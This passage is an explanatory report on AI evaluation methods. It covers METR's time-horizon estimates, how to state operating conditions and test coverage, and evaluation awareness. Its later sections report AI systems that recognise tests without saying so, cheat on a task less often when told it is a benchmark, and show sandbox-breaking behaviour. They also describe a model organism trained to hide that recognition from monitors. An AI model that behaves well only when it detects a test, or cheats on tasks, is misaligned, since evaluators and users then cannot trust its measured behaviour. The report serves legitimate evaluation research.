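They explain this by noting that an ability estimate draws on an AI system's results on all the tasks, and the flat stretch covers only some of them. METR's plot can therefore be a good chart of ability even where its hours and minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian argue against calling the plotted quantity a time horizon if the relationship between time and difficulty is not a straight line. They recommend showing the curve that converts time to difficulty next to any horizon plot.

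### The upper limit of the task suite

Task lengths limit what we can learn from the data about a time horizon, just as excitation does for an engineer's model. In its announcement of Time Horizon 1.1, METR counted 31 tasks that take people 8 hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version. It had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest.

Evaluators need tasks that an AI system often fails to find where its success rate falls to 50%. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends entirely on extrapolating the curve. For these reasons, Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

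METR then tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger AI system from Anthropic, in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. When METR added this result to its page on 8 May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

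Five tasks are too few to estimate a time horizon precisely, as a rough calculation shows. If the true success rate on them is 50%, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.25/5), or about 22 percentage points. With the slope of 0.6 implied for Opus 4.6, an error of that size changes the estimated horizon about fivefold. Results on shorter tasks narrow the range of plausible horizons, but only if the fitted curve has the right shape between the short tasks and the long ones.

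Changing the suite can also move estimates within the range it covers. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, it added 73, removed 15 and updated 53. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. For AI systems released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two versions of the suite measure slightly different things.

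METR has since extended the range with its 20 November update, which added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 16-hour and 30-hour limits therefore apply specifically to Time Horizon 1.1. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the nearly linear relationship between time and difficulty may not hold for longer tasks. A logistic fit alone would not reveal another flat stretch among those tasks.

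### Other reasonable ways to analyse the data

Barry refitted the results in many ways to see how much the choices matter. The table shows estimates for Opus 4.6. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes he reports.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's published method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for every AI system | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
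| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

Alternatives for the shape of the curve included methods that assume no particular formula and curves that allow more failures on easy tasks. Across the reasonable alternatives, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The horizons of most other AI systems varied less.

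Barry also tested how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The curve with a single slope for all AI systems predicted best on both measures he used. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon almost a third shorter than the published one.

Descriptions and solutions are public for about 15% of the tasks, so developers could have trained on them. Leaving these tasks out raised or lowered the 50% horizon by 5 to 10% for most AI systems, but lowered it by 40% for Opus 4.6.

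Almost all of this drop came from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. On one, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. Barry therefore suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can influence the result.

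Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. With this much noise, some tasks count as very long only because their times came out too high by chance, which tends to inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest AI systems. The noise also tends to lower 80% horizons, which are more sensitive to tasks whose times came out too short.

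To estimate the size of the effect, Barry added more noise to the human times, refitted the curve 200 times at each noise level and extended the trend back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, doubling the noise multiplied the 50% horizon by about 1.56 on the fitted trend, and dividing 11 hours 59 minutes by that factor gives the adjusted figure in the table. But single simulations ranged from no change to an increase of 150%, and Barry says he is least certain about the noise in the human times. Capping every task at 8 hours reduced recent 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%.

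Other corrections raise the estimates. METR averages only successful human attempts, so a task looks shorter if the people who would have needed longest gave up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Nobody has combined all the corrections, so their net effect on the 12-hour figure is unknown.

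The growth trend is much more stable than the horizons. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. If all human times are wrong by the same factor, horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours become 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, each still double the one before. But an error that grows with task length would change the trend. This could happen if METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

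### Two readings of the time horizon

Barry concludes that reasonable analysis choices generally keep estimates within METR's wide confidence intervals. He considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis, and the intervals already account for task choice. For Opus 4.6, each single change in the table leaves the estimate well inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but combining private tasks with the noise adjustment brings it to the lower edge.

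Most of the changes Barry tried lower the 50% horizons of recent AI systems. This weakens the defence, because the errors do not look like random scatter around the published figure. A reader who needs one number for Opus 4.6 has good reason to choose one below 12 hours, but the failed human attempts are a reason not to go too far below it.

Critics focus on what the hours mean. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argued in January 2026 that the metric provides almost no information about whether AI will soon replace many workers. He objects that METR's human testers were a small and biased sample and that the tasks are unrealistic. He takes his list of differences from real work from METR's own paper: programs score the results, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks have penalties for mistakes.

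METR describes similar limits on its results. Its human times are for people with little prior context, such as new hires, who would be slower than colleagues familiar with the project. METR also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. It expects horizons for different kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Witkin's objections therefore count strongly against claims about jobs, but matter less when comparing two AI systems on the same tasks.

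Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units. An extra degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature, but an extra benchmark point may mean a small improvement or a huge one. Lewis accepts that scores can rank AI systems but doubts that they show how much better one is than another.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is an example of the problem. Their ability scale partly addresses it, since each unit multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor. But equal steps in the odds may not be equally useful. For the same reason, METR's plot is better evidence of steady growth in horizons on these tasks than in practical ability.

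In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared METR's scale with records of actual work in November 2026. He puts the length of task that AI systems complete with 80% success at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes inside Google. METR-style horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

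Part of this gap comes from the unit. Naam notes that an expert in the field may do a METR task up to ten times faster than the human time suggests. If that factor applied in full, OpenAI's gap would shrink from 33 to about 3. Extrapolating from another index also adds error, and 80% horizons are sensitive to the slope of the curve. The comparison is good evidence that METR's hours do not carry over directly to work inside AI companies, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

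OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows the same thing without extrapolating. It estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take people two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also differed by the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that runs trained AI systems. A single time horizon would hide this kind of difference, which a residual check by task type is meant to find.

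Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for a valid time horizon but test only two, whether human time predicts difficulty and whether equal increases in the horizon mean the same thing everywhere. They assume the other three: that the tasks represent real work, that one ability per AI system is enough, and that human time has a consistent meaning and METR measures it well. Even the conditions they tested can fail on other kinds of tasks. When METR applied its method to tasks about understanding videos, human time was only weakly related to AI success.

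*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest assessment, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update still shows exponential growth in some capabilities but also includes tasks that call for judgement. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The AI systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

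## Stating operating conditions for AI behaviour

Evaluators often call a result "valid under the test conditions". Nobody can check this phrase until it names the conditions, the behaviour and a limit on failures. Here are two descriptions of a test of an invented customer support assistant:

- The assistant is accurate under test conditions.
- Version 3.1 of the assistant, with order lookup switched on, misstates the refund deadline in at most 1% of first replies to customers who write in English or Spanish.

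Another evaluator could repeat the test behind the second description and find it false. A buyer whose customers write in French can see that the description doesn't cover them.

Hollek and colleagues give a procedure for stating operating conditions. Evaluators first describe the operating environment, meaning their assumptions about who will use the AI system and how. They then set requirements for acceptable behaviour in that environment and split each one into acceptance criteria. In their example, a chatbot answers the public's questions during a measles outbreak and "must not increase transmission risk". People could interpret this requirement in many ways, so it is split into criteria such as asking about vaccination status when the chatbot doesn't know it and declining questions about other diseases. A grader must be able to check each criterion against a single reply and answer "yes",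 "no" or "cannot be determined".

Experts weight each criterion by the harm a failure would cause. Coverage is the weighted share of criteria that evaluators tested. If the criteria have weights of 5, 2 and 1 and evaluators test the first two, coverage is 7/8, or 87.5%. A chatbot that failed every test could still have 100% coverage, so a report needs to give both coverage and performance. It also needs to list the test conditions, because a criterion that evaluators tested only in English still counts as covered.

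### Ten conditions to state

| Condition | What to state | Entry for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Release, numerical precision, test dates | Version 3.1, 16-bit, 2 to 6 May |
| Prompt | The full standing instructions | Support prompt of 28 April |
| Tools | What the system could use | Order lookup, on or off |
| Sampling settings | Randomness and number of attempts | Default randomness, first reply only |
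| Context length | Amount of text before the question | 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 words |
| Number of turns | Messages before the scored reply | Up to six |
| Language | Each language tested | English, Spanish, German, Japanese |
| Topic | Subjects, and how often each came up | Billing, delivery, returns, accounts, warranties |
| User population | Who wrote the messages | Adult customers, from past messages |
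| Hostile or ordinary use | Whether testers tried to cause failures | Ordinary use only |

The dates matter because developers update AI systems, and the last row matters because a system's responses to ordinary messages are weak evidence of how it will respond to deliberate attacks. An AI system may also behave differently if it recognises a test, and no entry in the list can rule this out.

Each entry could be much more detailed. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, lists conditions for military systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. Prompts can contain typing errors, jargon or false assumptions that the system should correct. Documents can be poorly scanned, outdated or in conflict with one another. O'Brien suggests writing questions in pairs, such as the same question with and without a typing error, so that any difference in the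 answers comes from that one change. Even a simple system has more conditions than anyone can test, so evaluators have to choose the ones that matter most to users.

### How far one change can move a result

A condition belongs on the list if changing it could move the result by more than the error the user accepts. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measured how settings that evaluators change to save computing time affect results. The study used three openly available AI systems and two sets of about 2,000 questions on social bias, one text-only and one with images. In the reference runs, each system answered one question at a time and stored its parameters as 16-bit numbers.

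| Change from the reference run | Effect on accuracy in the six pairings of system and question set |
|---|---|
| Answering many questions at once | At most 0.35 points |
| 8-bit numbers | At most 0.75 points |
| 4-bit numbers | Down 2.4 to 7.05 points in five, up 1.1 in one |

The drops with 4-bit numbers were uneven. Half of the text questions are ambiguous because they leave out the information needed to single out a person. Qwen2.5-VL lost 4.45 points overall but 9.1 on the ambiguous questions. A change can also improve one measure and worsen another. With 4-bit numbers, Gemma-4's accuracy on the text questions fell by 7.05 points, while its score for biased reasoning improved from 2.84 to 2.24 (lower is better).

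El Kady and colleagues also cut the number of questions. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on five different halves of the image questions had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Across five subsets of about an eighth of the questions, the standard deviation was 2.9 points, so variation from the choice of questions alone could have hidden the effect of 4-bit numbers or been mistaken for it.

The study sets no general limit for an acceptable change, because that depends on the application. A buyer who can tolerate a one-point error could ignore the 8-bit setting in these tests but would have to state the 4-bit one. The study covers fairly small AI systems and multiple-choice questions, so the same settings might matter more or less for other systems and tasks. Changes to a conversation can have larger effects, as Khraishi and colleagues found when they switched AI systems before the last reply.

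### Listed conditions and Waymo's freeways

In automated driving, a system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its developer designed it for, such as places, road types, weather and traffic. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that this domain is part of any safety claim, so extending the claim to other conditions requires new evidence.

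The driverless taxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo had too few freeway miles to compare separately. None of the cities included gets much snow. The human estimate accounts for which parts of each city Waymo drives in but not for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

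Results also differ between cities. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin, it was 4% above, though on a small sample.

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company then paused freeway rides everywhere. Waymo said the encounters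 on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions.

The low crash rate is consistent with the ban because the comparison left out freeways. Including freeway miles would not have exposed the problem either, because a car that enters a closure without hitting anything does not raise the crash rate. Lin and colleagues treat the choice of outcome and the number of opportunities for it as separate parts of a claim. Here the relevant opportunities are closures, so a million freeway miles that include two closures give only two trials of how a car handles one.

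"Freeways" was also too broad an entry for a list of conditions. Waymo had paused freeway service in May after similar incidents, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. It resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that before lifting its freeway ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

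The company knows some of the support assistant's operating conditions before a conversation starts, such as which tools are switched on. Others may change partway through, as when a customer switches languages or pastes in a hostile instruction, and a listed limit on these conditions works only if something detects the change.

### A distribution over uses

Software reliability engineers describe how a program will be used with an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs that users are expected to give it. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models and defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile.

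As with the benchmark of short and long inputs, the overall rate depends on how common each kind of use is. Suppose the support assistant fails on 0.2% of billing questions and 5% of warranty questions. If 95% of the questions are about billing and the rest are about warranties, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.44%, and the chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure is 0.9956¹⁰⁰, or 64%. If warranty questions rise to 20% of the total, the failure rate becomes 1.16% and the chance falls to 31%, although the assistant has not changed.

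Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues divide uses of AI into domains, such as coding and law, and domains into subdomains, such as Python and C++. Results on Python also inform the estimate for C++, but results on law do not. With little data, the estimate depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand, so the researchers repeat the calculation over a range of starting beliefs and report the range of estimates.

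Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' calculation assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, so it does not apply to long conversations or to agents whose next step depends on earlier ones. They also note that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its few failures are catastrophic. The support assistant may therefore need a separate limit for failures such as revealing another customer's address.

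### The demands of each item

Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, set the limits of a system's operating conditions by predicting success for each use. They imagine six self-driving systems that all complete 62.5% of their journeys. One system's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on fog. For two more, it depends on both. For the last two, no simple rule based on winding and fog predicts success. Passengers could use the first four safely by choosing their journeys, but the 62.5% average doesn't show which journeys to choose.

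Their valid operating range is a set of uses that meets two conditions:

average predicted success ≥ ω

average prediction error ≤ σ

The evaluator chooses the thresholds ω and σ. The Brier score is one measure of prediction error. It is the average of (predicted chance − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose ω is 0.90 and σ is 0.10, and a predictor gives every use in a set a 95% chance of success. If 95% of them succeed, the Brier score is 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475, and the set qualifies. If only 70% succeed, the score is about 0.27, which exceeds σ, so the set doesn't qualify even though the predicted chance of success is still above ω.

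In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) predict whether a language model will succeed on an item by comparing its abilities with the item's demands. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social sciences and the volume of a task. GPT-4o used these scales to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. An AI system's ability on a scale is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, it will probably fail because the second demand is 4 and its ability on that scale is only 2.

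They then trained a separate predictor for each of 15 AI systems to estimate its chance of success from an item's ratings and a measure of how easily someone could guess the answer. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Items to predict | AUROC | Typical gap between predicted and actual success rates |
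|---|---|---|
| Similar to the items used for training | 0.84 | 1 point |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 points |

Two other predictors, which used the text of the items instead of the ratings, lost more accuracy on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore carry over to unfamiliar tasks better than the text does, although predictions based on them also get worse. The loss was largest for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks had too few very hard items to show where these systems fail. Current systems are much stronger, so testing them would require even harder items.

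### The range of a response curve

Some conditions are numerical settings, and evaluators can measure behaviour as they increase them. Steering, for example, changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed pattern, multiplied by a strength *m*, to its internal activations. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied *m* in two small language models and measured two effects.

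Preference is how strongly the language model favours a target concept, such as a positive tone. Usefulness is how likely the model is to give a sensible answer, with or without the concept. Xu and colleagues estimate both from the probabilities of a matched pair of answers, one with the concept and one without. If these probabilities are 3% and 1%, preference is ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.1 and usefulness is ln(0.04/0.96) = −3.2.

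As the steering strength *m* moves away from zero, preference changes almost linearly, then bends and levels off. Usefulness is highest near zero, stays close to its peak over a narrow range and then falls. An evaluator can set the boundary of the operating range at the strengths where usefulness drops by more than an agreed amount. This boundary applies only to the steering pattern, language model and tasks that produced the curves. Where preference changes almost linearly, a few measurements are enough to estimate the values in between, but around the bend the measurements need to be closer together.

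### Which boundary a user can check

The four kinds of boundary differ in what a user has to know and when.

| Boundary | What the user checks | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed conditions | Whether each condition is on the list | Before or during each use | Misses conditions that nobody listed |
| Distribution over uses | Whether the mix of uses matches the profile | After many uses | Hides a rare use that always fails |
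| Item demands | Whether predicted success is high enough | Before each use, once someone has rated the item | Predictions get worse on new kinds of task |
| Response curve | Whether the setting is within the range | Before each use | Covers one setting at a time |

A list of conditions and a profile can be combined. The support company could list its languages and tools, state a failure rate for its usual mix of questions, and send highly demanding questions to a person. The list is the natural starting point because staff and software can apply it to a single conversation. Within the listed conditions, a profile is needed to turn test results into an expected failure rate.

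### A support assistant with 120 combinations

Suppose the company varies four of the conditions in its test: 4 languages, 3 context lengths, 2 tool settings (order lookup on or off) and 5 topics. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 120 combinations. The evaluators run 300 trials, picking a combination at random for each with all 120 equally likely, and find no failures.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

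p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The failure rate is therefore at most about 1%. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

The bound applies only to the mix tested. Suppose customers always get a wrong answer in one of the 120 combinations, such as Japanese warranty questions with the longest context and order lookup off. The overall failure rate is then 1/120, or 0.83%, which is within the bound. The 300 random trials would miss this combination about 8% of the time.

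Spreading the trials evenly would give each combination two or three, enough to expose one that always fails. But three trials without a failure only show that a combination's failure rate is below about 63%. Getting the 1% bound for each combination separately would take 300 trials per combination, or 36,000 runs, and each bound would still have up to a 5% chance of being wrong. Being 95% confident that all 120 bounds hold at once would take about 775 trials per combination, or 93,000 runs.

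The first 300 trials can still support a claim about a different mix. If no combination is more than three times as common in actual use as it was in the test, each one contributes at most three times as much to the failure rate. The failure rate in use is then at most 3 × 1% = 3%, whichever combinations cause the failures. The company can check this condition by counting how often each combination occurs in its conversations.

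### Testing fewer combinations

Statisticians have designs that leave out most combinations by assuming something about how conditions interact.

| Design | Combinations | Runs at 300 each | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 120 | 36,000 | None about interactions |
| Every set of three settings | 60 | 18,000 | No failure needs four particular settings at once |
| Every pair of settings | 20 | 6,000 | No failure needs three or more particular settings at once |
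| One change at a time | 11 | 3,300 | Each condition has the same effect whatever the others are |

The last design starts from one standard combination and changes a single condition each time, which adds 3 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 10 combinations.

The pair design needs at least 20 combinations, because 4 languages and 5 topics make 20 pairs. The same 20 combinations can also cover the other two conditions. The languages are numbered from 0 to 3 and the topics from 0 to 4, and the two numbers are added for each combination. The remainder after dividing the sum by 3 determines the context length, and the remainder after dividing it by 2 determines the tool setting. Every pair of settings from any two conditions then occurs at least once. For example, if Spanish is 1 and returns is 2, the sum is 3 and the remainders are 0 and 1, which could stand for the shortest context with order lookup on.

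But the pair design includes only 20 of the 60 combinations of language, topic and context length. A failure that appears only when Japanese customers ask about warranties in long conversations may well go unnoticed. When a failure appears, the evaluators also need extra runs to find out which settings caused it.

The results of El Kady and colleagues show the risk of changing only one condition at a time. Using 4-bit numbers lowered Gemma-4's accuracy by 7.05 points on the text questions but raised it by 1.1 points on the image questions. An evaluator who tested the change only on images and assumed the same effect on text would have expected a small gain.

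Evaluators can also save runs by fitting a model that estimates one overall level and 10 separate effects from trials spread over all 120 combinations. Adding an interaction for every pair of settings takes another 35 parameters. The evaluators can then check the residuals for combinations where performance is worse than predicted. This works better with graded scores than with passes and failures, because a test without failures provides almost no information for estimating the effects. The trials also need to vary the settings enough to reveal each effect.

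### Tested, interpolated and untested conditions

A reader needs to know which conditions have direct evidence. A condition is tested if it had enough trials of its own to support the stated bound. It is interpolated if the claim relies on nearby tests and a stated assumption. Otherwise, it is untested. After the pair design, the support assistant's record might include these entries:

| Condition | Status | Basis |
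|---|---|---|
| Spanish, returns, 1,000 words, lookup on | Tested | 300 runs without failure |
| Spanish, returns, 50,000 words, lookup on | Interpolated | Every pair of these settings tested, but not all four together |
| 30,000 words of context | Interpolated | Assumes no sudden change between 10,000 and 50,000 words |
| 200,000 words of context | Untested | Beyond the longest context tested |
| Finnish | Untested | No trials in this language |
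| A new tool that issues refunds | Untested | No trials with this tool |
| Customers who try to obtain other people's data | Untested | Ordinary use only |

Interpolation makes sense between conditions that lie on a scale, such as context lengths, but not between languages or prompts. Demand ratings can partly solve this by placing items on common scales, but the predictions of Zhou and colleagues were somewhat weaker for new tasks and clearly weaker for new benchmarks. A report should therefore give an interpolated claim a wider margin of error than a tested one, and estimate that margin from conditions deliberately left out of the fit.

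The company can test its interpolation directly by running trials on some of the 100 combinations that the pair design leaves untested. Suppose the evaluators pick 10 at random, run 300 trials on each and find no failures. At 95% confidence, as many as 24 of the 100 could still contain a fault that 300 trials would have caught. The company may accept that risk for questions about delivery times. For a fault that could reveal customers' addresses, it would have to test the remaining combinations or restrict the assistant to the tested ones.

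## Conditions that change during or after the test

A list of operating conditions is useful only while they hold. For an AI system, they can change in three ways. The system may behave differently because it is being tested, its replies may change the inputs it receives later, and the system or its users may change after the test ends.

### The test as a condition

Suppose an AI system's chance p of an acceptable reply depends partly on whether it is in a test. In the form used for mixed-effects models,

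log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + β × T

where T is 1 in a test and 0 in actual use, and β is the effect of the test. Every trial in an evaluation has T = 1, so the results reveal only the sum μ + β. More trials measure that sum more precisely but cannot separate its two parts, just as an engineer who holds an input constant cannot estimate its effect.

The main reason to expect testing to change an AI system's behaviour is evaluation awareness, meaning that the system picks up cues that distinguish tests from real use. The support assistant's 300 trials without a failure put an upper limit of about 1% on its failure rate. If it recognised half of the trials as tests and was careful only in those, the other 150 would give a limit of only about 2%. If it recognised all of them, they would set no limit on its failure rate in real use.

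### How often AI systems recognise tests

The simplest way to measure whether AI systems can recognize an evaluation is to ask them. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked twelve AI systems which kind each record was. The systems' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, against 0.5 for random guessing. In each family of closed systems, the newest did best. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, because a system that cannot tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it unasked.

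Part of this skill may be a reaction to style. Every judge rated real conversations written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and which system wrote a conversation accounted for 11% of the variation in scores.

Evaluators also count how often a system mentions a test in its written reasoning, and the rates vary widely. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from 12.6% to 51.8% across the systems and safety benchmarks studied. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which used a different kind of test, reports rates below 5% for 11 of 15 systems. Definitions of a mention differ too. The grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026), for example, also count remarks about being in a sandbox or an artificial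 scenario.

A model may often recognize that it is being tested but rarely mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The rate of recognition when the models were asked afterwards rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6, while the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

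Researchers look in a system's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers trained on that activity could tell test prompts from real ones in all six systems studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. This does not show that a system recognised any particular prompt as a test.

To check such methods, Donnelly and colleagues needed a system whose unstated recognition of tests they could observe. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing AI systems that add a section sign to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training removed most talk of tests from its reasoning. When a prompt named it as one of those systems, it added the sign to 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, and to 14.8% of answers in real conversations.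 On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate was 5.0%, but it rose to 94.3% when the prompt also stated that this was an evaluation. The researchers then tested whether ten classifiers and two other families of methods could predict the sign from internal activity before it appeared. None consistently did better than chance.

This was an easy case because the system relied on conspicuous cues, so an evaluator learns little from finding no sign of recognition in a stronger system. Whether a system recognizes a test can also be ill-defined. Late in one training run, OpenAI researchers saw a system reason so elaborately about grading that they found it hard to say whether it thought it was in an alignment evaluation.

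Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude system. Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

Anthropic also used interpretability tools to look for cases where a model's recognition that it was being tested affected a specific choice. It found evidence of this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier systems, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changed the behaviour. Readers need the direction and size of the effect to correct the score.

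### Experiments that change recognition

Li and colleagues note that a system may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. OpenAI adds that a system may correctly recognise a safety test and still misjudge which behaviour would earn a reward.

One way to measure the effect is to tell the system that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) used a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat and added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The blogger calls the result tentative, and it covers one environment. The line may also have worked as a hint to behave well, whatever the system already believed. Both versions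 of the task were tests, so the 34% is not an estimate of cheating in real work.

To change test recognition inside the model, Feng and colleagues looked for the neurons in QwQ-32B and three versions of OLMo 3 whose activity differed most between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the reasoning. They then held those neurons at their average level for the rest of the reasoning. With 5,000 neurons fixed, mentions of a test fell to 1.4% or less in every combination of model and benchmark. Fixing randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

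In QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell. This looks like evidence that the system refuses partly because it believes it is in a test. But refusals also fell on questions where the system had never mentioned a test, from 56.5% to 46.4% with 30,000 neurons fixed, compared with 54.5% for random neurons. Feng and colleagues therefore split the fall into three parts:

| Possible cause of the fall in refusals | Share of the fall |
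|---|---|
| The reasoning no longer mentions a test | 4–10% |
| The fixed neurons also contribute directly to refusal | 48–57% |
| Weaker silent recognition, or other internal changes | 39–47% |

The first share is an upper limit, and its confidence interval includes zero. About half of the fall came from disabling part of the refusal mechanism, so that half is not evidence about tests. Silent recognition could account for all of the last share or none of it.

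Similar overlaps occur with behaviours other than refusal. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20b towards sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. This raised test recognition about as much as steering towards scheming did. Finding that recognition and another behaviour rise together therefore does not show which one causes the other.

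These interventions also leave the inputs unchanged, so a system that no longer mentions the test is still answering test questions, and its neurons have been altered. Evaluators can get closer to real use by taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the system under test write a new one. But Li and colleagues found that even after they regenerated the last nine messages, the identity of the system that wrote the original replies still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in test-likeness scores.

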